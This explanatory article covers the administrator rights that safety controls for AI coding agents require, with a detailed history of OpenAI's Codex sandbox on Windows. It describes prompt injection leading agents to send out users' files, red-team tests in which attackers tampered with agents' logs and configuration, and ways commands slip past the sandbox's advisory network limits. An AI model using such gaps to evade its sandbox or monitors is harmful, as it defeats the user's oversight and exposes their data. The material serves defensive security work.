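# Granting administrator rights to install safety controls for AI agents

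## Why a safety control can need more privilege than the agent it restrains

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task, carries out the actions the model chooses, feeds back the results and repeats until the task is finished. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do this on the developer's computer, where they edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Because models make mistakes and strangers can manipulate them, the makers of agents add safety controls, such as sandboxes that confine the agent, firewalls that cut its network access and monitors that watch it. Installing the stronger controls often requires administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole computer, including its accounts, firewall, services and system files. The agent normally runs without these rights, so a user who wants a safer agent may have to give the control more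 privilege than the agent has.

By default Codex can do whatever its user can do, as the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents in general rely on a single model that reads everything, from the developer's instructions and the user's request to web pages and files, and cannot distinguish one kind of text from another. The model's output then runs with the user's full authority, so a sentence planted in a web page (a prompt injection) can lead the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for macOS, mentions another risk, in which the model invents the name of a software package and the agent installs malware that goes by that name.

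Li and colleagues use "Ring 0", the name for a processor's most privileged mode, to mean that an agent has no second, lower level of privilege inside it for text that should not be trusted. Taken literally, the phrase overstates the agent's power, because an agent in an ordinary account cannot rewrite the kernel, the core of the operating system, or overrule an administrator. Since an administrator can do things that an ordinary user cannot, administrator rights make it possible to put a control where the agent cannot reach it.

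### Accounts, administrators and the elevation prompt

Operating systems attach permissions to identities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word *principal* for the entity that receives authorizations and is accountable for their use. Windows gives every principal a security identifier and every running program an access token containing the identifier of the account it runs under. When the program tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's list of who may read, write or execute it. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that programs pass their tokens to the programs they start. Windows therefore treats a copy of Git that the agent launches the same as one that the person launches.

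An administrator can take actions that affect other accounts. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* lists adding or removing a user account, copying files into the Windows or Program Files directory, scheduling automated tasks and browsing another user's folders. Firewall rules generally require administrator rights too, according to Wiesen. On Linux and macOS, the account with these powers is root.

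According to Microsoft, when an administrator signs in, Windows creates two tokens, a full one and an ordinary one without administrative privileges, and starts the desktop with the ordinary one. A program that needs the full token triggers User Account Control (UAC), which dims the screen and shows a prompt on a separate "secure desktop" that only Windows processes can access. An administrator clicks Yes or No, while a standard user has to enter the credentials of an administrator account. Running a program with administrator rights after this approval is called *elevation*.

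Employers can even turn off the prompt for administrator credentials. Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes a setting that automatically denies standard users' elevation requests, and says that most organizations whose staff work in standard accounts use it to reduce help desk calls.

### Sandboxes, firewalls and monitors

A sandbox is an execution environment in which the operating system limits the files, network and processes a program can reach. The limits also apply to every program started inside it, which matters because agents do much of their work through programs they start. *SideKernel* classifies sandboxes by where the security boundary lies. Linux containers and macOS's Seatbelt rely on the kernel shared with the rest of the computer, while a virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel.

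A firewall controls only network traffic, allowing or blocking each connection according to its destination, its port, or the program or account behind it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recommends that filters for agents not only block known bad traffic but also limit each component to its own approved destinations. The filters should cover every route out, since an attacker who finds the web browser blocked can try e-mail or the shell.

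A monitor observes or filters what an agent does without necessarily confining it. Pirch and colleagues had to build one when they attacked four general-purpose agents and needed a reliable record of which attacks had worked. They attached small observing programs to the Linux kernel. Watching the agent's own process was not enough, because the agent started other processes, and some agents also used Docker, a background service that runs containers, to start programs. Those programs appeared under Docker rather than under the agent, so the monitor also had to follow Docker's activity across the system. This shows why monitors tend to expand to cover the whole machine and to need the rights that go with it.

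### The reference monitor

The reason such controls need authority over the agent dates back to shared mainframes. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of the panel that studied the problem. The panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who can write and run arbitrary programs. A manipulated coding agent fits that description fairly well.

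The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Its implementation must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but it suspended the check for most of the time that the operating system was acting on the program's behalf, so it did not meet the requirement that the check always happen. Counting the operating system as part of the reference monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly, which showed that it could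 not protect itself.

According to Li and colleagues, a rule in the agent's written instructions, such as "never touch files outside this folder", meets none of the three requirements. Later text can override it, the model may not apply it, and nobody can establish in advance what the model will do with it. Rules in program code do better if they are in the right place. In tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found access checks inside individual tools instead of around the whole process, so the shell would write a file that the file tool had blocked.

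A safety control can need administrator rights because the agent must not be able to tamper with it. A control consists of rules and the code that applies them. Both belong to a principal, and the operating system lets that principal change or stop them. If the agent runs as the same principal, it can edit the rules, end the process that applies them, or start a new program without them. The control therefore has to belong to a principal that the agent cannot act as. An ordinary account cannot create another account, and it can usually rewrite any rule it can write for itself, so someone with higher authority has to put the control in place.

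Pirch and colleagues tested four agents that enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who could only send messages to the agents tampered with the log files of three and changed the configuration of two. The test favored the attacker by counting one success in three tries as enough, but a tamper-proof control would have withstood all three.

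Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the general difficulty with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can read a certain file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara may change the list of people who have access, then whether O'Hara may change who may change the list, and so on. In their simplest model of a protected computer, this chain of checks ends at a single bit in the processor, which user programs can switch on only by handing control to the supervisor program. On a personal computer, it ends, for most practical purposes, at the administrator.

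*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a Linux setup like this for one developer with one laptop. The agent runs under its own user ID (1001) in a container with a read-only file system and no special capabilities, and the host's kernel filters network traffic by user ID. The agent cannot change that filter because doing so requires root access, which it does not have. The design does not cover attacks on root or on the developer's own account.

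Some sandboxes don't need an administrator. *Sandlock* (2026) confines agents' programs using only Linux features that are open to ordinary accounts. The kernel has more privilege than the program and enforces limits that the program cannot lift. Somebody with authority over the machine had already installed that kernel and left those features available. Whether a control needs a *new* grant of rights therefore depends a good deal on what the operating system already offers ordinary users, which varies between systems.

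UAC also only partly separates an administrator's ordinary rights from their full rights. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, explained in January 2026 that an administrator's ordinary and full tokens belong to the same account and share its folders and settings, which gives malware many ways to gain full rights. A public collection lists 81 techniques for gaining administrator rights despite UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but others still worked on the latest Windows 11 without any prompt. An agent running in an administrator's account, or anyone who manipulates it, is therefore closer to administrator rights than the prompt makes it appear. Microsoft recommends a standard account for daily use, which closes most of these routes but also makes the safety control harder to install.

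### Least privilege and the size of the grant

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that programs and users should work with "the least set of privileges necessary" for the job, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse of a privilege. This *principle of least privilege* supports putting an agent in a sandbox, since an agent that edits one project doesn't need access to the rest of the disk. It is also a reason to be wary of the sandbox's installer. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a violation of their principles as a symptom of potential trouble that calls for careful review, rather than as breaking an absolute rule. Here, a reviewer would want to know how much power the control gets and how long it keeps it.

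The smallest grant is a *one-time elevation*. A setup program runs with administrator rights, creates an account or a firewall rule, and exits. The operating system then enforces the restriction, and no part of the control keeps administrator rights. The short duration provides only limited protection, because a program that has administrator rights for ten seconds can install something that stays for years.

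Other controls need *standing privilege*, which means they keep administrator-level rights for as long as they are installed, for example by running as a system service. A monitor that has to see every process needs standing privilege because it runs continuously.

A control may also need *repeated elevation*, which means administrator approval for setup and then again for updates, for repairs after somebody deletes a rule, and for removal. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* explains that most installers write to system locations that only an administrator can change. Windows also tries to recognize updaters and uninstallers, and asks for approval. Each prompt gives users a chance to refuse, but also makes them a little more used to clicking Yes. A vendor can avoid these prompts by installing a service that updates the control in the background, but this replaces repeated elevation with standing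 privilege.

### How the rights can go wrong

The simplest misuse is a malicious installer that poses as a safety tool or hides inside a genuine one. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) notes that attackers often use administrator rights to access private data and disable the system's security features without the user's knowledge. The UAC prompt helps somewhat by showing a gray background for a program from a verified publisher and a yellow one for a program that is unsigned or untrusted. But it gives much less information about what the program will do. Google Project Zero points out that the program in the prompt may not match the operation that follows.

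A component that isn't malicious can still have a flaw. If a service with administrator rights badly checks the requests it takes from ordinary programs, the agent, or whoever has manipulated it, can use the service to gain rights that the agent never had. This *privilege escalation* can leave the user worse off than with no control at all.

Such flaws are hard to avoid even for Microsoft, which makes the operating system. Its intended replacement for UAC, Administrator Protection, runs elevated programs under a separate, hidden account and destroys the administrator token when the program ends. Before the release, Microsoft invited a Project Zero researcher to look for problems, who found nine ways to gain full administrator rights silently.

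One of the nine problems depended on a quirk that the researcher had known about for years but never found a use for. Windows keeps a table of drive letters for each login session and creates it when a program in that session first looks up a drive. Under UAC, an administrator's elevated programs all share one session, so the table already existed by the time an attacker could act. Administrator Protection opened a new session for each elevation, so an attacker could create the table first, own it, and point drive C: at files they chose. The elevated program would then load its code from those files. Microsoft fixed all nine problems. In August 2026 it offered the feature on Windows 11, off by default.

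A legitimate holder of administrator rights can also use them beyond the purpose for which the user granted them. A vendor could collect data about programs unrelated to the agent, or an employer could use an agent monitor to watch staff. Anderson's panel similarly feared that "trap doors" in an operating system would let someone suspend its security controls, and it saw no way to rule them out where the manufacturer maintained the software. It wanted people with security clearances to write the security functions in a secure environment. That may suit an air force, but it doesn't help a person installing a coding agent at home. Who should hold authority over these controls remains in dispute.

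### When the answer is no

Some users will refuse to grant administrator rights, and others cannot grant them. The maker of the agent then has three options. The product can *fail closed*, so the agent does not run without its control. It can use a *weaker fallback*, a version of the control that needs no administrator rights. Or it can let the agent *run unprotected*, able to do everything its user can.

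Saltzer and Schroeder give a good argument for failing closed. People soon notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses access, because it stops someone from working, but they may not notice when it wrongly allows access. But Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would apply it routinely, and a user whose agent will not start may switch to one with no sandbox.

A weaker fallback avoids that but may mislead the user about how much protection is left. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk actions by AI systems, adopts the principle from earlier security work that a reduced mode of operation should be an explicitly restricted state, not an ambiguous kind of approval. If a coding agent's network block could not be installed without an administrator, this would mean withholding the tasks that are safe only with the block in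 place and showing the user which protection is missing.

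## OpenAI's Codex on Windows: from a sandbox without administrator rights to one that needs them

OpenAI first tried to confine Codex on Windows without requiring administrator rights. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the agent had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or turn on Full Access mode and let Codex run everything without asking. Constant approvals defeat the purpose of an agent that works by itself, and Full Access removes oversight. OpenAI says in its documentation that a sandbox reduces "approval fatigue" because the user approves a boundary once and Codex then does routine work inside it.

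OpenAI wanted Codex to read files almost anywhere, write only in the workspace (the folder where the user started it), and use the internet only if the user allowed it. macOS and Linux have tools that can enforce such limits on any command and everything it starts. Wiesen found nothing equivalent in Windows, so OpenAI built its own sandbox. According to *Commit Graph*, a copy of the change history of OpenAI's public Codex repository, on October 30, 2025, the company added an alpha version that needed no administrator rights. On December 9, it began adding the replacement, which does need them.

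### The Windows features that OpenAI rejected

AppContainer, Windows' sandbox for apps, works for programs whose access needs are known in advance. A photo editor, for example, might need only the pictures folder. Codex's needs can't be listed in advance because it runs whatever programs a task requires, such as Git (which records versions of source code), Python, package managers and build tools. Wiesen considered AppContainer's isolation strong but suited to much narrower work.

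Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. It can run almost any software, and its boundary is stronger than AppContainer's. But according to Microsoft, users have to install the programs they need inside it, and Windows discards everything when they close it. Codex has to work on a developer's own files with their own tools, so OpenAI would have had to set up each new desktop and connect it to the real one. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox, which would have left out many people who use Codex on their own laptops.

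Integrity levels were more appealing because they didn't require administrator rights. Windows assigns programs and files a level of trust, such as low, medium or high, and stops a program from writing to a file with a higher level even if the file's permissions would allow it. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and relabeled the workspace as low, and Windows would have blocked writes everywhere else. But every other low-integrity program on the computer could then also have written to the developer's source code, which the developer might later run with ordinary rights. Wiesen thought this was harder to justify than permissions that apply to a single sandbox.

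OpenAI has since added Microsoft's execution containers as an option that avoids these setup prompts. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a log of one OpenAI developer's changes, shows that the preference for them was off by default in September 2026.

### Limiting writes without an administrator

The prototype relied on a *synthetic* security identifier, which is one that software creates in Windows and that doesn't belong to any account. The list of who may read or change a folder can include such an identifier. OpenAI created one called sandbox-write. Only Codex's sandbox uses it, so giving it permission to change a folder doesn't give any other person or program access.

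The sandbox also used a *write-restricted token*, which carries a second list of identifiers besides the user's account. Windows allows a write only if the account and at least one identifier on that list both have permission. It checks only the account for reads, so the agent's commands could still read whatever their user could read.

Codex put three identifiers in the second list: sandbox-write, Everyone (the Windows group for permissions that apply to all users), and the identifier of the user's current login session. It then gave sandbox-write permission to change the workspace and any other folders the user had named in a settings file. In the design Wiesen describes, Codex also denies sandbox-write permission to change three folders in the workspace: .git, where Git keeps its history and settings, and .codex and .agents, which hold the agent's settings.

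Suppose a developer named Maya starts Codex in C:\work\shop, and the agent runs a Python program that tries to save a file, cart.py, there. Maya's account has permission to write to that folder, so the account check passes. The second list contains sandbox-write, which also has permission, so Windows saves the file.

If the same program tries to overwrite a spreadsheet in Maya's Documents folder, the account check passes again because the spreadsheet belongs to Maya. But Windows refuses the change because none of sandbox-write, Everyone and the login session has permission to make it. Maya can still edit the spreadsheet in Excel, which runs with an ordinary token and has to pass only the account check.

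None of this requires administrator rights. Maya controls the permissions on the project folder, and according to Microsoft, a program can start another with a restricted version of its own token without the special privilege otherwise needed to assign a token.

The design still needed several repairs. Because the second list had to include the Everyone group, a command could write to any folder open to Everyone, even outside the workspace. In November 2025 OpenAI began adding explicit denials to such folders, which work because Windows checks denials before grants, but this did not close the gap completely. *Windows*, OpenAI's guide to running Codex on that system, says that the sandbox cannot fully protect folders that trigger a warning about this access, and suggests removing the broad permission.

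Another problem was that Codex kept the file recording its synthetic identifiers in the workspace, where a sandboxed command could overwrite it and weaken the sandbox. The first version therefore didn't meet the old requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. On November 17 OpenAI moved the file to Codex's own folder in the user's profile.

The permissions also stayed in place after the task ended. Codex used the same synthetic identifier for every project, so when Maya moved from the shop to another project, commands in the new project could still write to the shop's folder. OpenAI gave each workspace its own identifier in February 2026.

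Wiesen accepted some drawbacks of a custom sandbox. Applying permissions to a large workspace can take a long time, and changing the sandbox's rules later may require going through the folders again. On macOS, Codex can instead generate a new rules file for Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. The weak network protection was a more serious problem.

### A network limit that programs could ignore

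OpenAI could not use Windows Firewall because setting its rules generally requires administrator rights. Instead, it changed the *environment variables* that Codex gave to each command. These are named settings that a program receives when it starts and can check if its programmers wrote it to.

One such variable, HTTPS_PROXY, gives the address of an intermediary through which a program should send its encrypted web traffic. Codex set it to an address on the user's own computer where no program accepts connections, so a package installer that followed the setting would fail to connect. A similar setting made Git's web connections fail. Git can also connect through SSH, a protocol for secure connections to other computers, so Codex set Git's SSH command to one that immediately exits with an error. Another variable exempted addresses on the computer itself, so programs could still reach, say,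 a test website running there.

OpenAI also supplied fake versions of ssh and scp, two programs that connect to other computers or copy files to them. Windows looks for a program in a list of folders and takes the first match. Codex put the folder with the fakes at the front of that list and changed the order in which Windows considers file types, so that Windows would find the fake scripts before the real programs.

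These measures stopped many common tools, and the user could then decide whether to allow the connection. But Wiesen calls the protection "advisory", because it only worked on programs that followed the settings. A program with its own networking code could still open a connection, and plenty of software ignores proxy settings without being malicious. In Anderson's terms, the limit did not apply to every attempt, and the restricted program could change the settings meant to restrict it.

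This was a serious weakness because the sandbox let commands read nearly all of the user's files. Blocking writes does not stop a manipulated agent from reading a confidential document and sending it to a stranger. Only the network limit could stop that, and a program could get around the limit without exploiting any flaw in Windows.

### Why the firewall needed separate accounts

Even if OpenAI had used administrator rights to add a firewall rule to the prototype, the rule would not have worked. It had to block network access for a command from Codex and any programs that command started, while leaving the rest of the computer online. Windows Firewall could not apply a rule to only those programs.

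Every sandboxed command carried the synthetic identifier, but Windows Firewall could not use it to block them because it cannot match a rule to the second list of identifiers in a restricted token. It can match the account to which the token belongs, but in the prototype this was the developer's own account. A rule that blocked Maya's account would also have disconnected her browser and e-mail.

OpenAI also could not pick out the commands by program. A rule against codex.exe would not have covered the copies of Git and Python that Codex starts, and a rule against python.exe would have blocked Python even when Maya ran it directly. Rules based on network addresses or ports would not have singled out the commands either. A rule against port 443, for example, would have blocked most encrypted web traffic from every program, but OpenAI wanted to block all outbound traffic from certain commands.

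The synthetic identifier was enough for Windows to restrict file access, but not network access. The remaining option was to run the commands under a different account, which the firewall could recognize. Creating the account and adding the firewall rule both require administrator rights, so OpenAI gave up its goal of avoiding elevation.

Codex can also run in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, a Linux environment where it can use its Linux sandbox instead of the custom Windows one. Users who don't already have the subsystem still need administrator rights, because OpenAI's instructions for installing it begin with opening a command window as an administrator.

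### What the elevated setup does

The newer design keeps the synthetic identifiers, the write-restricted token and its two checks. The main change is that the token belongs to one of two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline or CodexSandboxOnline, instead of the developer's account. The setup does four main things besides preparing the synthetic identifiers.

| Setup step | What OpenAI gained | What remains on the computer |
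|---|---|---|
| Create two local accounts | Windows can distinguish the agent's commands from the user's own programs | Two ordinary user accounts |
| Encrypt and store their passwords | Codex can start commands under these accounts without asking for a password | A file of encrypted passwords |
| Add a firewall rule | Windows blocks outbound traffic from the offline account | A rule tied to that account |
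| Grant read permissions | Commands can still use the developer's files and tools | Extra permission entries on folders |

*Elevated Sandbox 2*, the December 2025 change that introduced the two accounts, made both ordinary users rather than administrators, with random 24-character passwords that do not expire. The following month, OpenAI changed registry settings and folder attributes so that the accounts would "show up as little as possible". This keeps them out of the user's way but also makes it harder to notice what the setup added.

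Codex runs a command as CodexSandboxOnline if the command has permission to use the network, and as CodexSandboxOffline otherwise. The firewall rule applies only to the offline account and blocks all its outbound traffic, on any protocol and any type of network. Maya can download a package by running Python directly, but if Codex runs the same copy of Python through the offline account, Windows blocks the connection even if Python ignores proxy settings. The command lacks administrator rights, so it cannot remove the rule.

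By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder, which contains documents, downloads and many programs' settings. Once the agent's commands ran under a separate account, they would have failed at simple tasks that needed those files. OpenAI therefore had the setup grant the sandbox accounts access to the real user's profile, the Windows folder, the two Program Files folders and ProgramData where they lacked it. This can take a while, so it continues in the background after the user starts working.

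The default separation would have kept the agent out of most of the user's private files, but OpenAI used the setup to undo it because the sandbox was supposed to read whatever the developer could. The elevated design therefore protects much better against sending files out than against reading them. The broad read access is a larger risk when a command runs under the online account, which the firewall rule doesn't cover.

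The read permissions also caused trouble outside Codex. OpenSSH, which many developers use for SSH connections, reports a problem when other users can read a person's private keys, and the setup had given two other users that access. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped granting read access to the .ssh folder and nine others, according to *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*. The list includes .aws, .azure and .kube, which hold settings and often credentials for cloud services. OpenAI gave the OpenSSH problem as its reason, but the change should also make it harder for a manipulated agent to read those credentials. The change did not remove permissions that an earlier setup had added.

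### Passwords that the wrong account had encrypted

Codex needs a sandbox account's password each time it starts a command under that account, but the command must not be able to read the password. The setup encrypts the password with the Windows Data Protection API, so Codex doesn't have to keep its own encryption key. Microsoft's *Some choices for encrypting data* (2024) explains that a program can choose user scope, which lets only the same user on the same computer decrypt the data, or machine scope, which lets any user on that computer decrypt it.

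OpenAI first used user scope, the stricter choice, but it was unsuitable for a program that needs an administrator. The repository change *use machine scope instead of user scope for dpapi*, from January 22, 2026, fixed a bug in which the setup encrypted the passwords as an administrator and Codex then tried to decrypt them as a different user. This could happen when a developer with a standard account asks a colleague to enter administrator credentials at the UAC prompt, because the setup then runs under the colleague's account while Codex runs under the developer's. A developer who is also an administrator would probably not have noticed the bug, since Windows keeps both of an administrator's tokens under one account.

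With machine scope, Codex can decrypt the passwords regardless of who approved the setup. So can any other account that obtains the file, including the sandbox accounts. OpenAI had kept the file in a folder that the sandbox accounts could read, so in the same change it moved the file to a new folder called .sandbox-secrets, denied the sandbox accounts access to that folder and had the setup delete the old copy. The folder's permissions now protect the passwords from the agent's commands, while the encryption mainly helps if someone copies the file to another computer. In its guide, OpenAI warns users not to send this folder when they report a problem.

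### Four layers, with administrator rights in one

The finished design has four layers: codex.exe, the setup program, a command runner, and the agent's command. Codex.exe manages the conversation between the user and the model, and runs with the user's ordinary rights. When the sandbox needs setup work, codex.exe starts the setup program, codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe, which is the only layer that uses administrator rights.

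OpenAI put the setup code in a separate program so that codex.exe never needs administrator rights. Windows grants those rights to a whole program, so if the setup code had been in codex.exe, the parts that handle text from the model would also have run with administrator rights during setup. Wiesen also wanted long-running setup work to continue independently of codex.exe, and wanted to keep Windows-only code out of the versions of Codex for other systems.

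The command runner exists because Windows restricts how one program can start another. OpenAI first planned to have codex.exe log in as the sandbox user, make a restricted version of that user's token and start the command with it. Windows blocked only the last step, probably because it requires a special privilege. Microsoft exempts a program from that requirement if the token is a restricted version of the program's own, but this token came from the sandbox user.

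OpenAI solved the problem by having a process that runs as the sandbox user perform the last two steps. Codex.exe uses the stored password to start codex-command-runner.exe as that user. The runner already has the user's token, so it can restrict the token and start the command with the restricted version. None of this needs administrator rights. In Maya's case, codex.exe runs as Maya, the runner runs as CodexSandboxOffline, and Python runs as CodexSandboxOffline with the additional check on writes.

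The sandbox user needs to execute the runner but should not be able to replace it. On some computers, Codex had trouble starting the runner from the folder where Windows had installed it. In March 2026 OpenAI began copying the runner to a folder that the sandbox accounts could read but not change. It left the setup program in its original, trusted location, which was sensible because that is the one program that asks for administrator rights.

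### How long the grant lasts

Codex can usually adjust the sandbox without another UAC prompt. When Maya opens a new project, codex.exe runs the setup program with ordinary rights to update the folder permissions, skipping the account and firewall steps. The December 2025 code requires elevation only if the accounts' stored details are missing or the setup's version number is out of date.

That second condition means the elevation is not strictly one-time. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI raised the version number so that existing users would go through setup again, because some of their folder permissions had drifted from what the sandbox expected. It raised the number again nine days later, along with the change to the encrypted passwords. Early users could therefore have needed an administrator more than once in a month, which is more trouble for someone who has to call the help desk than for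 someone who can click Yes.

Still, Codex has no service running as an administrator once the setup and its background work have finished. Windows itself enforces the firewall rule and the file permissions. If setup fails or the user refuses it, Codex can fall back on the prototype, which OpenAI kept as the weaker of its two Windows sandboxes.

The changes made during setup become more of a problem when someone wants to remove Codex. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox*, an article on a consumer technology site, describes a GitHub discussion from February 2026 in which users reported that permission entries for the sandbox accounts remained across their disks after they had uninstalled Codex. Some blamed these entries for faults in unrelated programs and said the faults stopped only after they removed the entries by hand. These reports are second-hand but plausible, given how many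 folders the setup changes. A complete uninstaller would have to find and remove all those entries and delete the two accounts and the firewall rule, which would again require administrator rights.

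## Codex where the user is not an administrator

Maya could approve Codex's setup because she was an administrator on her own computer. On a laptop from an employer or a university, she would more likely have a standard account, and Windows would either prompt her for an administrator's credentials or deny the request automatically. She might not discover this until after installing Codex, because the Windows app comes from the Microsoft Store, which can usually install apps without an administrator, and Codex requests administrator rights only when it sets up the sandbox.

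### Why the setup fails

According to OpenAI, setup most often fails because someone declined the UAC prompt, or because the computer blocks new local users or groups, changes to firewall rules, or the logon rights that the sandbox accounts need. Some other company policy may also block part of the setup.

All of these causes except the declined prompt can stop the setup even after an administrator has approved it, because an organization's central policy generally overrides changes an administrator makes on one computer. A developer with administrator rights on a work laptop could click Yes and still not get the stronger sandbox.

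Error 1385, for example, usually means that Codex has created the sandbox accounts but Windows will not let them start commands. A Windows account needs permission for each type of logon it uses, such as at the keyboard, over the network or for a scheduled task. The setup changes the computer's local policy to let the sandbox accounts run commands, but a central policy can undo that. OpenAI advises users to ask their IT team whether the device's policy grants the necessary rights, and to compare policies if only some teams or computers have the problem.

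Intruders also create inconspicuous local accounts with passwords that never expire, so an IT team has some reason to hesitate before letting Codex create them. A policy that stops Codex may be working as intended.

### What the weaker sandbox leaves out

If Codex can't finish the elevated setup, it can switch to the *unelevated* sandbox, which developed from Wiesen's prototype. Users can also select this sandbox in Codex's settings file. It still limits where commands can write, and by default it runs them on a private desktop, separate from the user's windows. But it has no separate account for the agent's commands and no firewall rule, so a manipulated agent can send out private files through any program that ignores the proxy settings.

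Letting commands read fewer files could compensate for the unelevated sandbox's weaker network limit. OpenAI added this option to the elevated sandbox, but the unelevated sandbox can't enforce it. According to OpenAI's description of the change, the unelevated sandbox fails closed if a policy restricts what commands may read. That is better than ignoring the policy, but it means that commands can run in the unelevated sandbox only with the broader read access.

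Codex tells users that something went wrong. *Codex Store App* (2026), a June post on a forum run by BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing administrator rights, quotes the notice as "Couldn't set up agent sandbox with admin permissions". Users can tell from this which step failed, but they have to look in OpenAI's guide to learn that the network limit is now weaker. Codex also still allows the tasks that depend most on the missing firewall rule, such as working with confidential files.

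OpenAI describes the unelevated sandbox as a way to keep working while someone investigates the problem, not as the preferred long-term setup for companies. That makes sense when an IT team is investigating, but a person at home who declined the prompt has no such team and may keep using the weaker sandbox indefinitely.

### A Store app that needs an administrator later

The BeyondTrust post came from someone trying to get the elevated sandbox working for other people. The poster blamed OpenAI's decision to distribute Codex through the Microsoft Store and said that users got an ordinary UAC prompt. The only reply said that control over Store apps was still limited and that new features might help.

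In July 2026 another person described the same difficulty while deploying the app to several devices. By then OpenAI had turned the Codex app into a new desktop app, named ChatGPT, that combines Codex with ChatGPT, as OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains. The deployment worked, but the users were not administrators and could not get past the UAC prompt that followed.

IT departments normally avoid such prompts by having a management tool install software through SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with very broad rights, so the employee doesn't need any special rights. Here, Codex asked for elevation only after installation, when the employee opened the app under their own account. Someone pointed the deployer to an existing bug report and a request for a standalone installer, but the deployer replied that neither seemed to offer a way to give standard users the elevated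 sandbox.

We can't tell from these individual accounts how many organizations had the problem, but they show that Codex can sometimes be installed for a standard user when its stronger sandbox can't.

### How a routine refresh came to need an administrator

After the first setup, Codex is supposed to refresh folder permissions with the user's ordinary rights. In May and June 2026, some users found that it could not.

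Codex uses the same program, codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe, for both the elevated setup and the ordinary refresh. A Windows program can include a *manifest*, a block of information that can specify whether the program needs administrator rights. If the manifest doesn't specify this, Windows may treat the program as an installer and require elevation, based on clues such as the word "setup" in the file name.

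*Codex Desktop for Windows* (2026) traces the history. It is a bug report that Codex wrote after a user asked it to diagnose a different fault. On May 20, OpenAI merged a change that removed the step for adding a manifest to its sandbox programs. Two days later, someone reported that Windows was treating the setup program as an installer. On June 3, OpenAI merged a change that restored the manifest. An AI agent's account of its own software deserves some caution, but the dates fit what users reported at the time.

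One of them described the failure on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails with os error 740*. This user was running Codex 0.135.0 on Windows 11 Home without administrator rights. Codex tried to start the refresh as an ordinary program, and Windows returned error 740, which means the operation requires elevation. The agent's command never started. The unelevated sandbox also failed on that computer, with a different error, so the user had no working sandbox.

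Another user with a standard account recorded the error on June 3. Codex had put copies of the setup program in two places. The copy in the app's installation folder completed a refresh, but the copy in the user's profile failed with error 740 when a different Codex tool called it. Ordinary commands ran but returned no output, even after the user reinstalled the app or selected the unelevated sandbox. Because this user was following Microsoft's advice to work in a standard account, Codex was unusable for real work.

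Version 0.137.0 seemed to fix the problem for the forum user who had version 0.135.0, and a later reply in the same discussion mentioned no trouble from version 0.139 onward. So error 740 was probably a short-lived packaging fault. But it shows that an update can make a step require administrator rights when it previously needed only ordinary ones. OpenAI had also deliberately caused repeat approvals in January by raising the setup's version number.

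Changes to the user's own files or settings can have a similar effect. OpenAI warns that the sandbox may stop working after someone moves a project or changes permissions or Windows policies. It suggests restarting Codex, then retrying the elevated setup. If retrying requires a new approval, a standard user has to find an administrator again.

*Codex Desktop for Windows* describes a more specific case from August. Windows had refused to start the setup program, this time with error 5, "Access denied". The user got around this by making the app use another copy of Codex. The refresh then ran but failed on a folder outside the project that the user had told Codex it could write to. An administrator owned the folder, and a program with ordinary rights could not change its permissions. Adding this one folder to the settings therefore required more than the original approval covered.

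In this August case, Codex failed closed. It completed neither a simple read-only command nor a file edit, and it did not automatically retry them without a sandbox. The user could still approve individual commands to run outside the sandbox. Codex therefore seems to be stricter after a failed refresh than after a failed first setup, when it can offer the weaker sandbox.

Failing closed protects users only if they don't work around the failure. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, a user found that the sandbox accounts existed and were enabled, but every sandboxed command failed, even after a complete reinstallation. Commands with elevated permissions still worked. A user with a deadline might well start approving elevated commands instead, which would leave them less protected than the unelevated sandbox would.

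### Setting up the sandbox in advance

An administrator can run the setup before the user needs it. *Codex tip*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, suggests opening a command window as an administrator and entering `codex sandbox setup --elevated --current-user`. The user then selects the elevated sandbox in the settings file and restarts Codex.

The last part of the command seems, from its name, to make Codex prepare the sandbox for whoever runs the command. If Maya has a standard account and a colleague opens the window with their own administrator credentials, Windows runs the command as the colleague, so Codex might prepare the sandbox for the colleague instead of Maya. The January bug with the encrypted passwords also arose because one person approved the setup and another used Codex.

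The post also recommends installing PowerShell, a Windows command shell, from Microsoft's MSI installer instead of the Microsoft Store, because the Store version is installed for one user and the sandbox account may not be able to run it. According to the post, permission errors were causing Codex to send more actions to its automatic reviewer, which took time and used up the user's allowance. An administrator who prepares the sandbox may therefore also have to check that the sandbox accounts can run the developer's tools.

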